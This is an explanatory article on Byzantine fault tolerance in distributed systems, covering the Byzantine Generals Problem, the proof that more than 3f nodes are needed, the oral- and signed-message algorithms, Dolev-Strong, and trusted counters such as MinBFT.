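# Byzantine faults: how distributed systems cope with components that may do anything

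## What is a Byzantine fault, and how does it differ from a crash?

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a common task and communicate only by sending messages to one another. Each computer, or each process running on one, is called a node. How a node fails determines how hard it is for the others to carry on. In a crash fault, the simple case, the node stops and sends nothing more, and everything it sent before then was correct. In a Byzantine fault, the node may behave in any way. It may stop, send wrong values, misreport what other nodes sent, or act together with other faulty nodes. It may also equivocate, which means sending different things to different peers when the protocol (the rules every node should follow) calls for one message to all. Equivocation causes most of the difficulty.

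A Byzantine fault need not be malicious. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of several processors that read one input from the same wire. If the unit driving the wire is faulty, it can put out a marginal signal, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors then hold different values even though they all work correctly. When computer scientists write that a faulty node "lies", they mean only that it sent something false.

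### Where the problem and the name come from

The problem came out of aviation. According to SRI's own account, *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked the Californian research institute in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of aeroplanes. NASA was then studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) explain in *SIFT* that the crew of earlier airliners could take over from a failed computer, whereas the new aircraft would depend on computer control for their safety. Their machine, SIFT, ran each task on several processors and typically took a two-out-of-three vote on the results.

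Voting requires processors to run roughly in step, so they have to resynchronize their clocks from time to time. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which set itself to the median of the three readings it saw. Suppose clock A reads 102, clock B reads 100, and clock C is faulty. If C shows 900 to both, A and B still agree, because both see 102 as the median. But suppose C shows 103 to A and 99 to B. Then A sees 100, 102 and 103 and keeps its own value, while B sees 99, 100 and 102 and keeps its own. If C goes on like this, the two good clocks never correct each other, and they drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no algorithm for three clocks can prevent this, and they describe one that works with four.

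Lamport recalls in a later note that until then engineers had generally assumed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, and that people on the SIFT project had formulated the problem before he arrived at SRI. Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and the general impossibility result, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport contributed a version with digital signatures. They published the results in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which calls the goal "interactive consistency" and does not use the word "Byzantine".

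The name came two years later, and Lamport says he wrote the second paper mainly to introduce it. He had noticed that Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem got a lot of attention because it was told as a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. In it, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, assuming that no one in such a closed country would read the paper and take offense. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere, so Lamport made them Byzantine instead.

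### What the correct nodes must achieve

A correct node is one that follows its protocol throughout. In the consensus problem each node starts with an input, and the correct nodes must settle on one output. A protocol for it has to meet three demands:

- Agreement: no two correct nodes decide differently.
- Validity: the decision depends on the inputs in some stated way.
- Termination: every correct node eventually decides.

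Consensus requires nodes to agree, respect the inputs, and terminate. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet together. Nodes that always output 0 agree and terminate, nodes that each output their own input respect the inputs and terminate, and nodes that never output anything violate neither agreement nor the rule about inputs.

Validity conditions vary in strength. In the generals' version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. If he is loyal, every loyal lieutenant must obey it, and if he is a traitor, they need only all do the same thing. Decentralized Thoughts (2025), a research blog on distributed computing, uses a weaker condition, under which the output must be the input of some node. This is sensible when faulty nodes merely lose messages, but it means little when they are Byzantine, because the "input" of a Byzantine node is whatever it claims.

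Agreement and validity are safety properties, which rule out wrong decisions, while termination is a liveness property, which requires that a decision is eventually made. Safety and liveness can conflict, because a node that waits for more evidence before deciding is safer but slower, and it waits forever if the evidence never arrives. How far a protocol can guarantee both depends on what its designers assume about message delays.

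### The ladder of fault models

Omission faults and timing faults fall between crashes and Byzantine faults. A node with an omission fault runs its program correctly but fails to send or receive some messages. A node with a timing fault sends the right message, but earlier or later than the specification allows.

Each fault model includes the milder ones. A crash is an omission fault in which every message is lost from some moment on, an omission is a message with infinite delay, and a Byzantine node may do any of this and more. A protocol that tolerates some number of Byzantine faults therefore tolerates the same number of milder ones, in any mixture. But a protocol designed only for crashes is not guaranteed to work once a single node sends a wrong value.

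The hierarchy of failures varies by source. Lecture notes from UMass put a "response failure", a wrong value or a wrong step in the program, between timing and arbitrary failures. Notes from UNSW divide crashes into three types: a fail-stop server halts in a way that its clients can detect, a fail-resume server halts and later restarts, and a fail-silent server halts without its clients knowing. Detection matters because a node that gets no reply from a fail-silent peer cannot know whether the peer is dead or slow.

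Classes of fault are worth distinguishing because a protocol becomes more complex and needs more resources with every type of fault it tolerates. For this reason, *Atomic Broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1985) derives a family of protocols, one for each class. Neighbouring fault models can differ greatly in how many faulty nodes a protocol can tolerate. For omission faults, with a known bound on message delay, Decentralized Thoughts gives a protocol that works for any number of faulty nodes f smaller than the total n and takes at most f + 1 rounds of messages. It guarantees only the weak validity described above, and its agreement condition applies only to the non-faulty nodes. For Byzantine faults without signatures, agreement is impossible if a third or more of the nodes are faulty.

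### What "arbitrary" means

"Arbitrary" is best read as a quantifier. Pease and colleagues define their goal in this way, and the definition repays a slow reading. Take n nodes, of which at most f are faulty. A scenario is a complete record of one possible exchange of messages: the private value of each node, what each node reported to each other node, what it reported about others' reports, and so on. A scenario is consistent with a set N of nodes if every node in N reports truthfully throughout. A protocol then succeeds if, for every set N of at least n − f nodes, and for every scenario consistent with N,

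1. each node in N computes the true private value of every other node in N, and
2. any two nodes in N compute the same value for every node in the system, faulty ones included.

The two conditions must hold whatever the nodes outside N report. This covers the worst that a cracked solder joint, a programming error or an intruder could produce, so the definition doesn't need to include how likely a fault is, what caused it or whether it was deliberate.

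SIFT's designers had to assume Byzantine faults because they wanted failure rates too low to measure by testing, which meant proving reliability mathematically. Such a proof must cover every failure whose probability nobody can quantify, however implausible, so Wensley and colleagues required clock synchronization to survive even behaviour that seemed "unrealistically malicious". In his tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) recommends the Byzantine assumption for life-critical systems but thinks that assuming fail-stop faults is enough for most other applications. The choice depends on whether the harm an unforeseen failure could do justifies the extra nodes and messages.

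Faulty nodes can behave arbitrarily, but their power is limited. We can imagine a single adversary controlling all the faulty nodes, of which there are at most f. If there are more, the system may still work, but this is not guaranteed. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" also assumes that the adversary cannot interfere with messages between two correct nodes or make a faulty node impersonate a correct one.

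If the protocol uses signatures, the cause of the fault matters, and so does the adversary's computing power. Lamport and colleagues consider both random malfunction and an intelligent opponent. To guard against random malfunction, a node can sign a message M, coded as a number, by multiplying it by a secret odd number K and keeping the remainder modulo P, a large power of two. A malfunctioning node would produce the right signature with a probability of about 1/P. An intelligent opponent could forge these signatures, because anyone who has the number needed to check them can work out K from it. Guarding against such an opponent requires cryptography and the assumption that the adversary cannot do the enormous computation needed to break it.

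Theorists also distinguish adversaries by when they choose which nodes to corrupt. A fixed adversary chooses before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one chooses during the run, after seeing messages, up to the same total f. The distinction doesn't matter for a protocol that makes no random choices, because a node corrupted in round five is indistinguishable from one that was faulty all along but behaved correctly for four rounds, which the guarantee already covers. With randomness, the distinction can be decisive. Suppose that 1,000 nodes, of which the adversary may control 200, leave each decision to a randomly drawn committee of 20. A fixed adversary will control about four committee members on average, but an adaptive one can wait for the draw and corrupt all 20.

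### Replicated state machines

Consensus is mainly used for state machine replication, which makes a service reliable by running copies of it, called replicas, on several nodes. A state machine here is any program that holds some state and processes requests one at a time, with outputs that depend only on the sequence of requests. If all correct replicas start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, they produce the same outputs, and a vote over the outputs hides the faulty replicas. The replicas get the same sequence by using consensus to agree on each input, as *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* (Lampson, 1996) describes.

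Voting works only if the correct replicas are deterministic. Schneider's example is a controller that reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator in a loop. If each replica reads the sensor itself, the readings happen at slightly different moments. Three healthy replicas might get 20.1, 20.2 and 20.4 and send three different commands. There would then be no majority, and a fourth replica with damaged memory couldn't be told apart from the healthy ones by voting. Schneider's solution is to move the reading out of the state machine. A separate client reads the sensor once and submits the value as a request, so every replica computes from the same number. Clocks and random numbers inside a replicated program cause the same problem and can be handled the same way.

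Lamport and colleagues state that a solution to their problem guarantees only that all processors use the same input, which may itself be wrong. If a broken sensor sends the same absurd reading to every processor, they will all use it. The defence against this is to install several sensors.

According to Schneider, this scheme needs 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine faults, so that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones. It needs only f + 1 to tolerate f fail-stop faults, because any output that appears is correct. Both figures assume that the replicas have already agreed on the requests, which is the most demanding part when nodes can be Byzantine.

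### Three replicas and one fault

Suppose replicas A, B and C vote on whether to process request X or Y next, and two votes decide. Any two replicas then form a quorum, a set large enough for its joint vote to count. If A and B vote for X and A then crashes, B and C can continue because they form a quorum. They cannot overturn the decision by mistake, because B has a record of its vote. The same holds whichever replica crashes, since any two groups of two drawn from three replicas share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 member, which has a record of the earlier vote. In general, 2f + 1 replicas with quorums of f + 1 survive f crashes, because the remaining replicas still form a quorum and any two quorums share at least one replica. Five replicas can therefore survive two crashes. A complete protocol also needs rules for competing proposals, but its safety depends on this overlap.

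Now suppose B is Byzantine instead. A favours X and C favours Y. B sends A a vote for X and sends C a vote for Y. A counts two votes for X, its own and B's, and decides X. C counts two votes for Y and decides Y. One faulty node out of three has made the two correct ones decide differently.

The quorums still overlap, but the node they share can no longer be assumed to vote only once and report its vote truthfully. A and C cannot protect themselves by waiting for the third vote, because its sender may have crashed and the vote may never arrive. Comparing votes does not help either, because if A tells C that B voted for X, C has two contradictory statements and cannot tell whether A or B is faulty. To tolerate f faulty nodes, any two quorums must share more than f nodes, so that at least one shared node is correct. Four nodes with quorums of three can tolerate one fault, since any two such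 quorums share two nodes. Pease and colleagues proved that, without signatures, no smaller system can do so.

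## Why does agreement need more than three nodes for every faulty one?

Without signatures, no protocol for three nodes can tolerate a Byzantine one, however many rounds of cross-checking it adds to the vote. To prove this, and to find protocols that work with four nodes, Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender. A commanding general sends an order to his n − 1 lieutenants, under the two conditions given earlier, which the paper calls IC1 and IC2 (for "interactive consistency"):

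- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commanding general is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

"Loyal" means correct and "traitor" means faulty. IC1 follows from IC2 when the commander is loyal, so it matters only when he is a traitor. To reach a joint decision, the generals can run the procedure n times, each acting as commander once to send his own opinion. Every loyal general then holds the same list of opinions and applies the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

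### Oral messages

The sender of an oral message has full control over its contents, so a traitor can misreport what he heard from someone else. Lamport and colleagues make three assumptions about the messengers:

- A1: Every message that a general sends arrives correctly.
- A2: The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- A3: The receiver can detect the absence of a message.

A1 and A2 are the limits on the adversary described earlier. A3 prevents a traitor from blocking a decision by staying silent, because a lieutenant who receives no order can default to "retreat". In a real machine, A2 requires fixed lines between processors, because a switching network could itself be faulty. A3 requires a timeout, which in turn requires a limit on message delay and clocks that roughly agree. All three assumptions help the loyal generals, so if three generals cannot solve the problem under them, they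 cannot solve it on a worse network either.

### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He cannot tell the two situations apart, so he must attack in both.

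Lieutenant 2 faces the same problem with the orders reversed. The commander has told him to retreat, but his colleague reports an order to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and the colleague is a traitor, so he must retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

This argument covers only one report from each lieutenant, but a protocol might use many. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of such reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results about this kind of algorithm. Later experience supports this advice. Rushby (1992), in *Formal Verification of an Oral Messages Algorithm for Interactive Consistency*, recalls that his group at SRI found several errors in the published analysis of a related clock synchronization algorithm when they checked it by machine in 1988. A colleague,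 Shankar, found small errors in the analysis of a more general clock scheme.

### The proof with a ring of six

Pease and colleagues had already given a rigorous proof in 1980, which holds even if the nodes exchange messages forever. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives an argument that is easier to follow. Three nodes A, B and C each have an input of 0 or 1, and the correct nodes must agree on an output. If the correct nodes all have the same input, they must output it, a condition called validity. If this task is impossible, the generals' problem is too, because a solution to the generals' problem would let each node send its input as commander and then output the majority of the three values.

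Assume that some protocol does the task despite one faulty node. Make two copies of each node, one with input 0 (A0, B0 and C0) and one with input 1 (A1, B1 and C1), and connect the six in a ring:

A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – back to A0

Each node has the same kinds of neighbours as in the original triangle, so it can run its program unchanged. A B-node, for example, still sits between an A-node and a C-node. The six nodes will send messages and produce outputs, even though the ring isn't meant to solve anything, and we can work out what some of those outputs must be by looking at neighbouring pairs.

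- B0 and C0 hear from A0 and A1. In the triangle, a faulty A could send B whatever A0 sends in the ring and send C whatever A1 sends. B0 and C0 are thus in the same position as two correct nodes with input 0 and a faulty A, so both output 0.
- A1 and B1 are in the same position as two correct nodes with input 1 and a faulty C, so both output 1.
- C0 and A1 are in the same position as a correct C with input 0 and a correct A with input 1, where a faulty B acts like B0 towards C and like B1 towards A. They must output the same value.

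But C0 outputs 0 and A1 outputs 1. This is a contradiction, so the protocol cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how the programs work, so it covers any number of rounds and any rule for weighing reports.

The argument assumes that the faulty node can produce the messages it needs. When B0 and C0 are the honest nodes, a faulty A has to simulate the other four nodes in the ring. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n≤3f* (2019), the bound holds in general if the adversary can simulate n + f parties, which here is 3 + 1 = 4. Signatures can prevent this simulation because a faulty A cannot sign as B without B's key. Proof of work, which requires participants to use computing power, may also prevent it, because an adversary with the resources of f parties cannot do the work of n + f.

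Letting nodes make random choices does not remove the bound. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021) considers an easier task, in which the only forbidden disagreement is one correct node outputting 0 while another outputs 1, and each condition may fail with probability at most ε. In the ring, C0 outputs 0 with probability at least 1 − ε, and A1 outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, so both happen with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The agreement condition allows this conflict with probability at most ε, so 1 − 2ε ≤ ε, which means ε is at least 1/3. For every three-node protocol, some adversary can therefore make one of the conditions fail with probability at least 1/3.

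### From three nodes to any number

Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by showing that a protocol for a large army would also give one for three generals. They call the large army Albanian and the small one Byzantine.

Suppose a protocol lets six Albanian generals cope with two traitors. Three Byzantine generals could then run it by each simulating two Albanians. The Byzantine commander simulates the Albanian commander and one lieutenant, and each Byzantine lieutenant simulates two Albanian lieutenants. If one of the three Byzantines is a traitor, at most two of the six Albanians misbehave, which the protocol can handle by assumption. All the loyal Albanian lieutenants then obey the same order, and each loyal Byzantine lieutenant obeys the order his two Albanians obey. IC1 and IC2 therefore hold for the three Byzantine generals despite the traitor. That is impossible,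 so the six-general protocol cannot exist.

The same construction works whenever n is between 3 and 3f, because three generals can then divide the n roles so that each plays at most f. The smallest sizes that work are 4 nodes for one fault, 7 for two and 10 for three. Five or six nodes tolerate no more Byzantine faults than four do. A majority of correct nodes is not enough. If two of five nodes are faulty, no protocol can guarantee that the other three agree. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, states the result for a network with bounded delays: without prior setup, such as an agreed list of public keys, reliable broadcast is possible if and only if fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt.

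### Approximate agreement is no easier

To test whether the difficulty comes from requiring exact agreement, Lamport and colleagues relax both conditions in a version of the problem where the commander orders a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants need only attack within 10 minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within 10 minutes of the time he ordered.

If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also use it to send an exact order. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant what he decided and does the same, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

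If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant's time is within 10 minutes of the one sent, so he reads the order correctly without asking anyone. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most 10 minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. They therefore cannot initially make opposite decisions. If only one decides, the other copies him, and if neither does, both retreat. The three generals would then have solved the exact problem, which is impossible, so they cannot solve the approximate one either.

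The same argument works for any fixed tolerance, not just 10 minutes, because the commander can choose two times that are more than three tolerances apart. The simulation from the previous section then extends the result to all n up to 3f.

### The algorithm OM(m)

The problem is solvable with more than 3f nodes. Pease and colleagues published a general algorithm in 1980, but Rushby calls their description of it "a challenge to comprehension". The 1982 paper recast it as the Oral Message algorithm, OM(m), where m is the number of traitors it is designed to tolerate.

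OM(0) assumes there are no traitors. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant, and each uses what he receives, or "retreat" if he receives nothing. For m greater than 0, OM(m) has three steps:

1. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant relays the value he received, or "retreat" if he received none, to the n − 2 other lieutenants. He does this by acting as commander in OM(m − 1).
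3. Each lieutenant now has one value for every lieutenant, himself included, and uses the majority of them. If there is no majority, he uses "retreat".

The table gives the values that the loyal lieutenants hold after relaying in two runs of OM(1) with four generals. In the first run, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells the other two lieutenants that the order was to retreat. In the second, the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, and nothing to Lieutenant 3, who records the default.

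| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Value for Lt 1 | Value for Lt 2 | Value for Lt 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack | retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |
| Commander | 3 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |

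When Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants outvote him. When the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and relay his orders truthfully, so they hold identical lists and any fixed rule gives them the same result. With only three generals, a loyal lieutenant can't outvote a traitorous one. The loyal lieutenant would hold one "attack" and one "retreat", find no majority, and retreat against a loyal commander's order.

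With two traitors, a single round of relaying is no longer enough. The commander and a lieutenant may both be traitors, and that lieutenant can relay different orders to different colleagues. The relays therefore need the same protection as the original order, so OM(2) uses OM(1) to send them.

The majority votes also have to be nested. An example in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's has seven processes, two of them faulty, and a correct general. After two rounds of relaying, the lowest level of a process's message tree holds 30 values. Only 12 of them came through correct processes alone, and the other 18 are deceptive, so a single vote over all 30 could give the wrong answer. The process instead votes within six groups of five, one for each lieutenant whose report the others passed on, and then takes a majority of the results. In the four correct lieutenants' groups, three of the five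 values came through correct processes, so those groups give the right value and outvote the other two.

### Why it works

The proof is by induction on m and uses a lemma about loyal commanders, which states that OM(m) satisfies IC2 if there are at most k traitors and more than 2k + m generals. For m = 0, the lemma holds because the lieutenants receive a loyal commander's value correctly and use it. For larger m, a loyal commander sends the same value v to all n − 1 lieutenants, and each loyal lieutenant relays it to the others using OM(m − 1). Since n − 1 is greater than 2k + (m − 1), the lemma for m − 1 applies, so every loyal lieutenant receives v from every other loyal lieutenant. There are more than 2k lieutenants and at most k are traitors, so most are loyal and the majority value is v.

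The main theorem is that OM(m) satisfies both conditions if there are more than 3m generals and at most m traitors. For m = 0 there are no traitors, so both conditions hold. For larger m there are two cases.

If the commander is loyal, the lemma with k = m gives IC2, and IC1 follows. If he is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are more than 3m − 1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(m − 1), so the theorem for m − 1 applies to each relay. Any two loyal lieutenants therefore get the same value for every lieutenant, including the traitors, and so compute the same majority.

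The lemma is necessary because the theorem alone cannot handle a loyal commander. With seven generals and two traitors, both traitors may be lieutenants. Each lieutenant then relays the order using OM(1) among six generals, two of them traitors, and OM(1) cannot tolerate two traitors in general. But six is greater than 2 × 2 + 1, so the lemma still guarantees that the loyal lieutenants' relays succeed, which is all this case requires.

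This proof has held up better than those of the clock algorithms. According to Rushby, Bevier and Young published a machine-checked version in 1990 and also checked that no algorithm of this class tolerates more faults. Verifying the algorithm took them about a month, and they thought the published proof had glossed over some complexity. Rushby doubted this and formalized the algorithm again in a different system, staying close to the published proof. He found the verification straightforward and attributed the difference to small choices in how the two teams formulated the problem.

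### What it costs

OM(m) needs a lot of messages. With four generals and one traitor, the commander sends 3 messages and each of the 3 lieutenants relays the order to the other 2, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9. With seven generals and two traitors, the three rounds take 6, 6 × 5 = 30 and 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages, for a total of 156. Ten generals with three traitors need 3,609. These totals are for a single order, so if all seven generals send their opinions, they need 7 × 156 = 1,092 messages.

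Lamport and colleagues point out that generals can reduce the number of messages by combining them, and in some later algorithms without signatures the number grows only polynomially. OM(m) takes m + 1 rounds, and Fischer and Lynch proved that any solution that copes with m traitors must sometimes take that many.

OM(m) also assumes that every general can send messages directly to every other. Lamport and colleagues extend it to sparser networks, provided that each general has 3m suitable neighbours, from which separate paths lead to every other general. With only 3m + 1 generals, this again requires a direct line between every pair. A failed line counts towards the m faults, because the generals at either end cannot tell whether the line or the other general has failed.

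### The scope of the bound

The impossibility proof depends on a faulty node being able to lie about what other nodes told it. Pease and colleagues show that if faulty nodes can withhold reports but not falsify them, the problem is solvable for any number of faults. Signatures come close to enforcing that restriction when message delays have a known bound. When the bound holds only from some unknown time on, agreement again requires that fewer than a third of the nodes be faulty, even with signatures, because of how quorums must overlap.

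The bound also applies only to agreeing on what a sender said; 2f + 1 nodes are enough for the later vote on outputs. Nodes can agree on a false value, as with the broken sensor, and traitors can still sway a close vote. Suppose five loyal generals and two traitors use OM(2) to exchange opinions and then take a majority vote. If three of the loyal generals favour attack and two favour retreat, the traitors can both vote for retreat and tip the result, four to three. Lamport and colleagues accept this outcome because they consider neither decision bad when the loyal generals are almost equally divided. If the loyal generals all favour the same plan, the traitors cannot change the result.

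## Can signatures or trusted hardware lower the number of nodes needed?

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor because a lieutenant can invent an order and attribute it to the commander. Digital signatures prevent this. To their three assumptions about messengers, Lamport and colleagues add a fourth, A4, which has two parts:

- Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and the receiver can detect any change to a message he has signed.
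- Anyone can check whether a signature is genuine.

A4 does not protect the signatures of traitors, who may sign for one another. But a loyal commander's order now carries proof of its origin, so a traitor can withhold it but cannot alter it or replace it with another.

### The signed-message algorithm SM(m)

SM(m) is the signed-message version of OM(m) and tolerates up to m traitors. Each lieutenant records every distinct order he receives with valid signatures.

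1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order that is not yet in his set adds it. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed the copy he received, he adds his own signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not signed it.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same fixed rule to his set. If the set holds one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it holds several, any rule will do as long as everyone uses the same one, so let it be "retreat".

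Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. He wants to tell Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat, but he has no retreat order signed by the commander. Lieutenant 1's set of orders therefore contains only "attack", so he attacks.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and a signed "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant passes on what he received, so both have the same two orders, and both retreat. They also know the commander is a traitor, because only he could have signed both orders.

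The same algorithm works for any number of generals and traitors. A loyal commander signs only one order, so no other can enter a loyal lieutenant's set, which gives IC2. IC1 then needs proof only when the commander is a traitor. In that case, any order one loyal lieutenant accepts must also reach the others. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed his copy, he sends it to the rest. If m lieutenants have signed it, at least one of them is loyal, because at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors. That loyal signer sent the order to everyone when he first accepted it.

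Signatures also allow the network to have fewer connections. OM(m) requires each general to have 3m suitable neighbours, whereas a version of SM with extra rounds of relaying works as long as every two loyal generals are connected by a path of loyal generals. No algorithm can work without such paths, because traitors could then cut one loyal general off from another.

### The Dolev-Strong protocol

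Step 3 of SM(m) does not specify how a lieutenant knows that no more messages can arrive. A deadline alone is not enough, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows with a two-round protocol for one traitor in which lieutenants accept any order the commander has signed. A traitorous commander sends nothing in round 1 and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 accepts the order but has no round left to pass it on, so he attacks while Lieutenant 2, who has received nothing, retreats.

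*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982; journal version 1983) solves this by requiring that an order arriving in round k carry the signatures of k different nodes, starting with the commander. The late "attack" has only one signature in round 2, so Lieutenant 1 discards it. Because the commander is the only traitor, the missing signature could only come from a loyal lieutenant, who would have sent the order to everyone.

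With f faulty nodes, the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. Suppose the commander and one lieutenant are traitors, so there are three rounds, and they prepare an "attack" order signed by both.

- If they show it to Lieutenant 1 in round 2, he accepts it, adds a third signature and sends it on. It reaches the other loyal lieutenants in round 3 with the three signatures it needs.
- If they wait until round 3, the order is one signature short, and everyone who receives it discards it.

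In general, an order accepted in the last round has f + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to a correct node, which has already sent the order to all the others.

A correct node needs to relay only the first two different orders it accepts, because two are enough to prove that the commander is faulty, after which everyone uses the default. This keeps the number of messages on the order of n², whereas earlier algorithms needed exponentially many. The messages can be long, since each carries up to f + 1 signatures. Dolev and Strong's algorithm for systems without signatures needs more than 3f nodes, 4f + 4 rounds and on the order of n⁵ messages.

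Dolev and Strong also extended Fischer and Lynch's lower bound of f + 1 rounds from unsigned messages to messages of any kind. The bound holds even if faulty nodes only fail to relay messages. The proof assumes that f rounds are enough and starts with a run in which every node is correct and the commander orders an attack. It then changes the run one message at a time, choosing each change so that at least one correct node cannot notice it. That node's decision stays the same, and by agreement so do the decisions of the other correct nodes. These steps lead to a run in which the commander sends nothing. The same can be done starting from "retreat", so the decision would be the same whichever order a loyal commander gave, which contradicts IC2. The proof needs at least f + 2 nodes.

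### Why a replicated service still needs a correct majority

Dolev-Strong lets the correct nodes agree on what a sender said, however many nodes are faulty. A replicated service must also answer clients, which requires the correct nodes to outnumber the faulty ones. Suppose two of three replicas are faulty and a client asks for an account balance. The correct replica replies 100 and the other two reply 0. Signatures prove which replica sent which reply, but not which reply is right. To tolerate f faulty replicas, the client still needs f + 1 matching replies, so the service needs 2f + 1 replicas, as any vote over outputs does.

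The client cannot avoid this by checking the signatures behind the agreement. In Dolev-Strong, an order with two signatures is valid if it arrives in round 2 but not if it arrives in round 3. As Decentralized Thoughts points out, a replica cannot prove when it received a message to a client who was offline at the time. The protocol therefore fails for such clients once half the replicas are faulty.

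A majority of nodes must also be correct when every node has its own input and the correct nodes must output any input they all share. With only 2f nodes, f could have input 0 and the other f input 1. The nodes with input 0 must output 0, because the others may all be faulty and behaving as if their input were 1. By the same reasoning, the nodes with input 1 must output 1, so if all the nodes are correct, they disagree. With signatures and a known bound on message delay, 2f + 1 nodes are enough. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives a randomized protocol for this case that takes an average of 10 rounds against a fixed adversary and 16 against a strong adaptive one, regardless of f.

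Without a known bound on delay, signatures alone no longer help, and the requirement goes back to 3f + 1.

### Counters that a faulty node cannot reset

Trusted hardware can bring the number down to 2f + 1 again. Its main purpose is to stop equivocation, which *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) identifies as the reason agreement needs more than 3f nodes. If nodes send everything on a broadcast channel that all the others hear, more than 2f nodes are enough.

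Computers on an ordinary network have no such channel. Each replica can instead contain a small trusted component that keeps working correctly even if the rest of the machine is Byzantine. *Attested Append-Only Memory*, by Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, proposed a log (A2M) that a node can add to but not rewrite. The component signs statements about what the log contains. A later design, TrInc, reduced this to a counter that never goes backwards and a signing key.

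MinBFT, a replication protocol for 2f + 1 replicas, uses a similar counter. Bessani, Correia and colleagues explain in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) that whenever a replica sends a protocol message, its trusted component increases the counter by one and signs the message together with the new value. The other replicas process that replica's messages in order and accept no gaps.

In the earlier example with three replicas, the faulty replica B sends A a vote for X and C a vote for Y. With a counter, the two votes must carry different numbers, say 47 for X and 55 for Y. A processes number 47 and counts a vote for X. Number 55 shows C that messages 47 to 54 exist, so C waits for them. If B withholds number 47, C processes nothing from B after 46. If B sends all the messages, C finds the vote for X, then the contradictory vote for Y, and ignores B from then on. C does not count the vote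 for Y in either case.

Any two quorums of f + 1 replicas out of 2f + 1 share at least one replica. That replica may be faulty, but it can no longer vote for different things in the two quorums, so 2f + 1 replicas are enough, as in the crash-tolerant protocol.

Other protocols prevent equivocation instead of detecting it. In Hybster, the trusted component signs at most one message for each step of the protocol, such as "proposal for request 12". A receiver can then accept a message without checking the sender's earlier ones. However, the component is more complex because it has to contain some of the protocol's rules.

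### Non-equivocation needs signatures too

*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) shows that preventing equivocation is not enough to lower the number of nodes needed when message delays have no bound. Suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C. A is correct and sends message m, but its link to C is slow. B is faulty and behaves towards C as if A had sent a different message, m′. B does not equivocate, because it tells nobody anything that conflicts with this.

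C cannot distinguish this from a run in which A sent m′, B accepted it, and A then crashed. In that run B is correct and has accepted m′, so C must accept it too. C therefore accepts m′ here as well, while A accepts m. B has broken agreement by misreporting what someone else said, as the traitorous lieutenant did in the original problem.

A signature prevents this trick, because B has no copy of m′ signed by A. Clement and colleagues prove that with unbounded delays, neither non-equivocation nor signatures on its own reduces the number of nodes needed below 3f + 1, but the two together make 2f + 1 enough. A2M and TrInc work because they provide both, since any node can check their signed statements.

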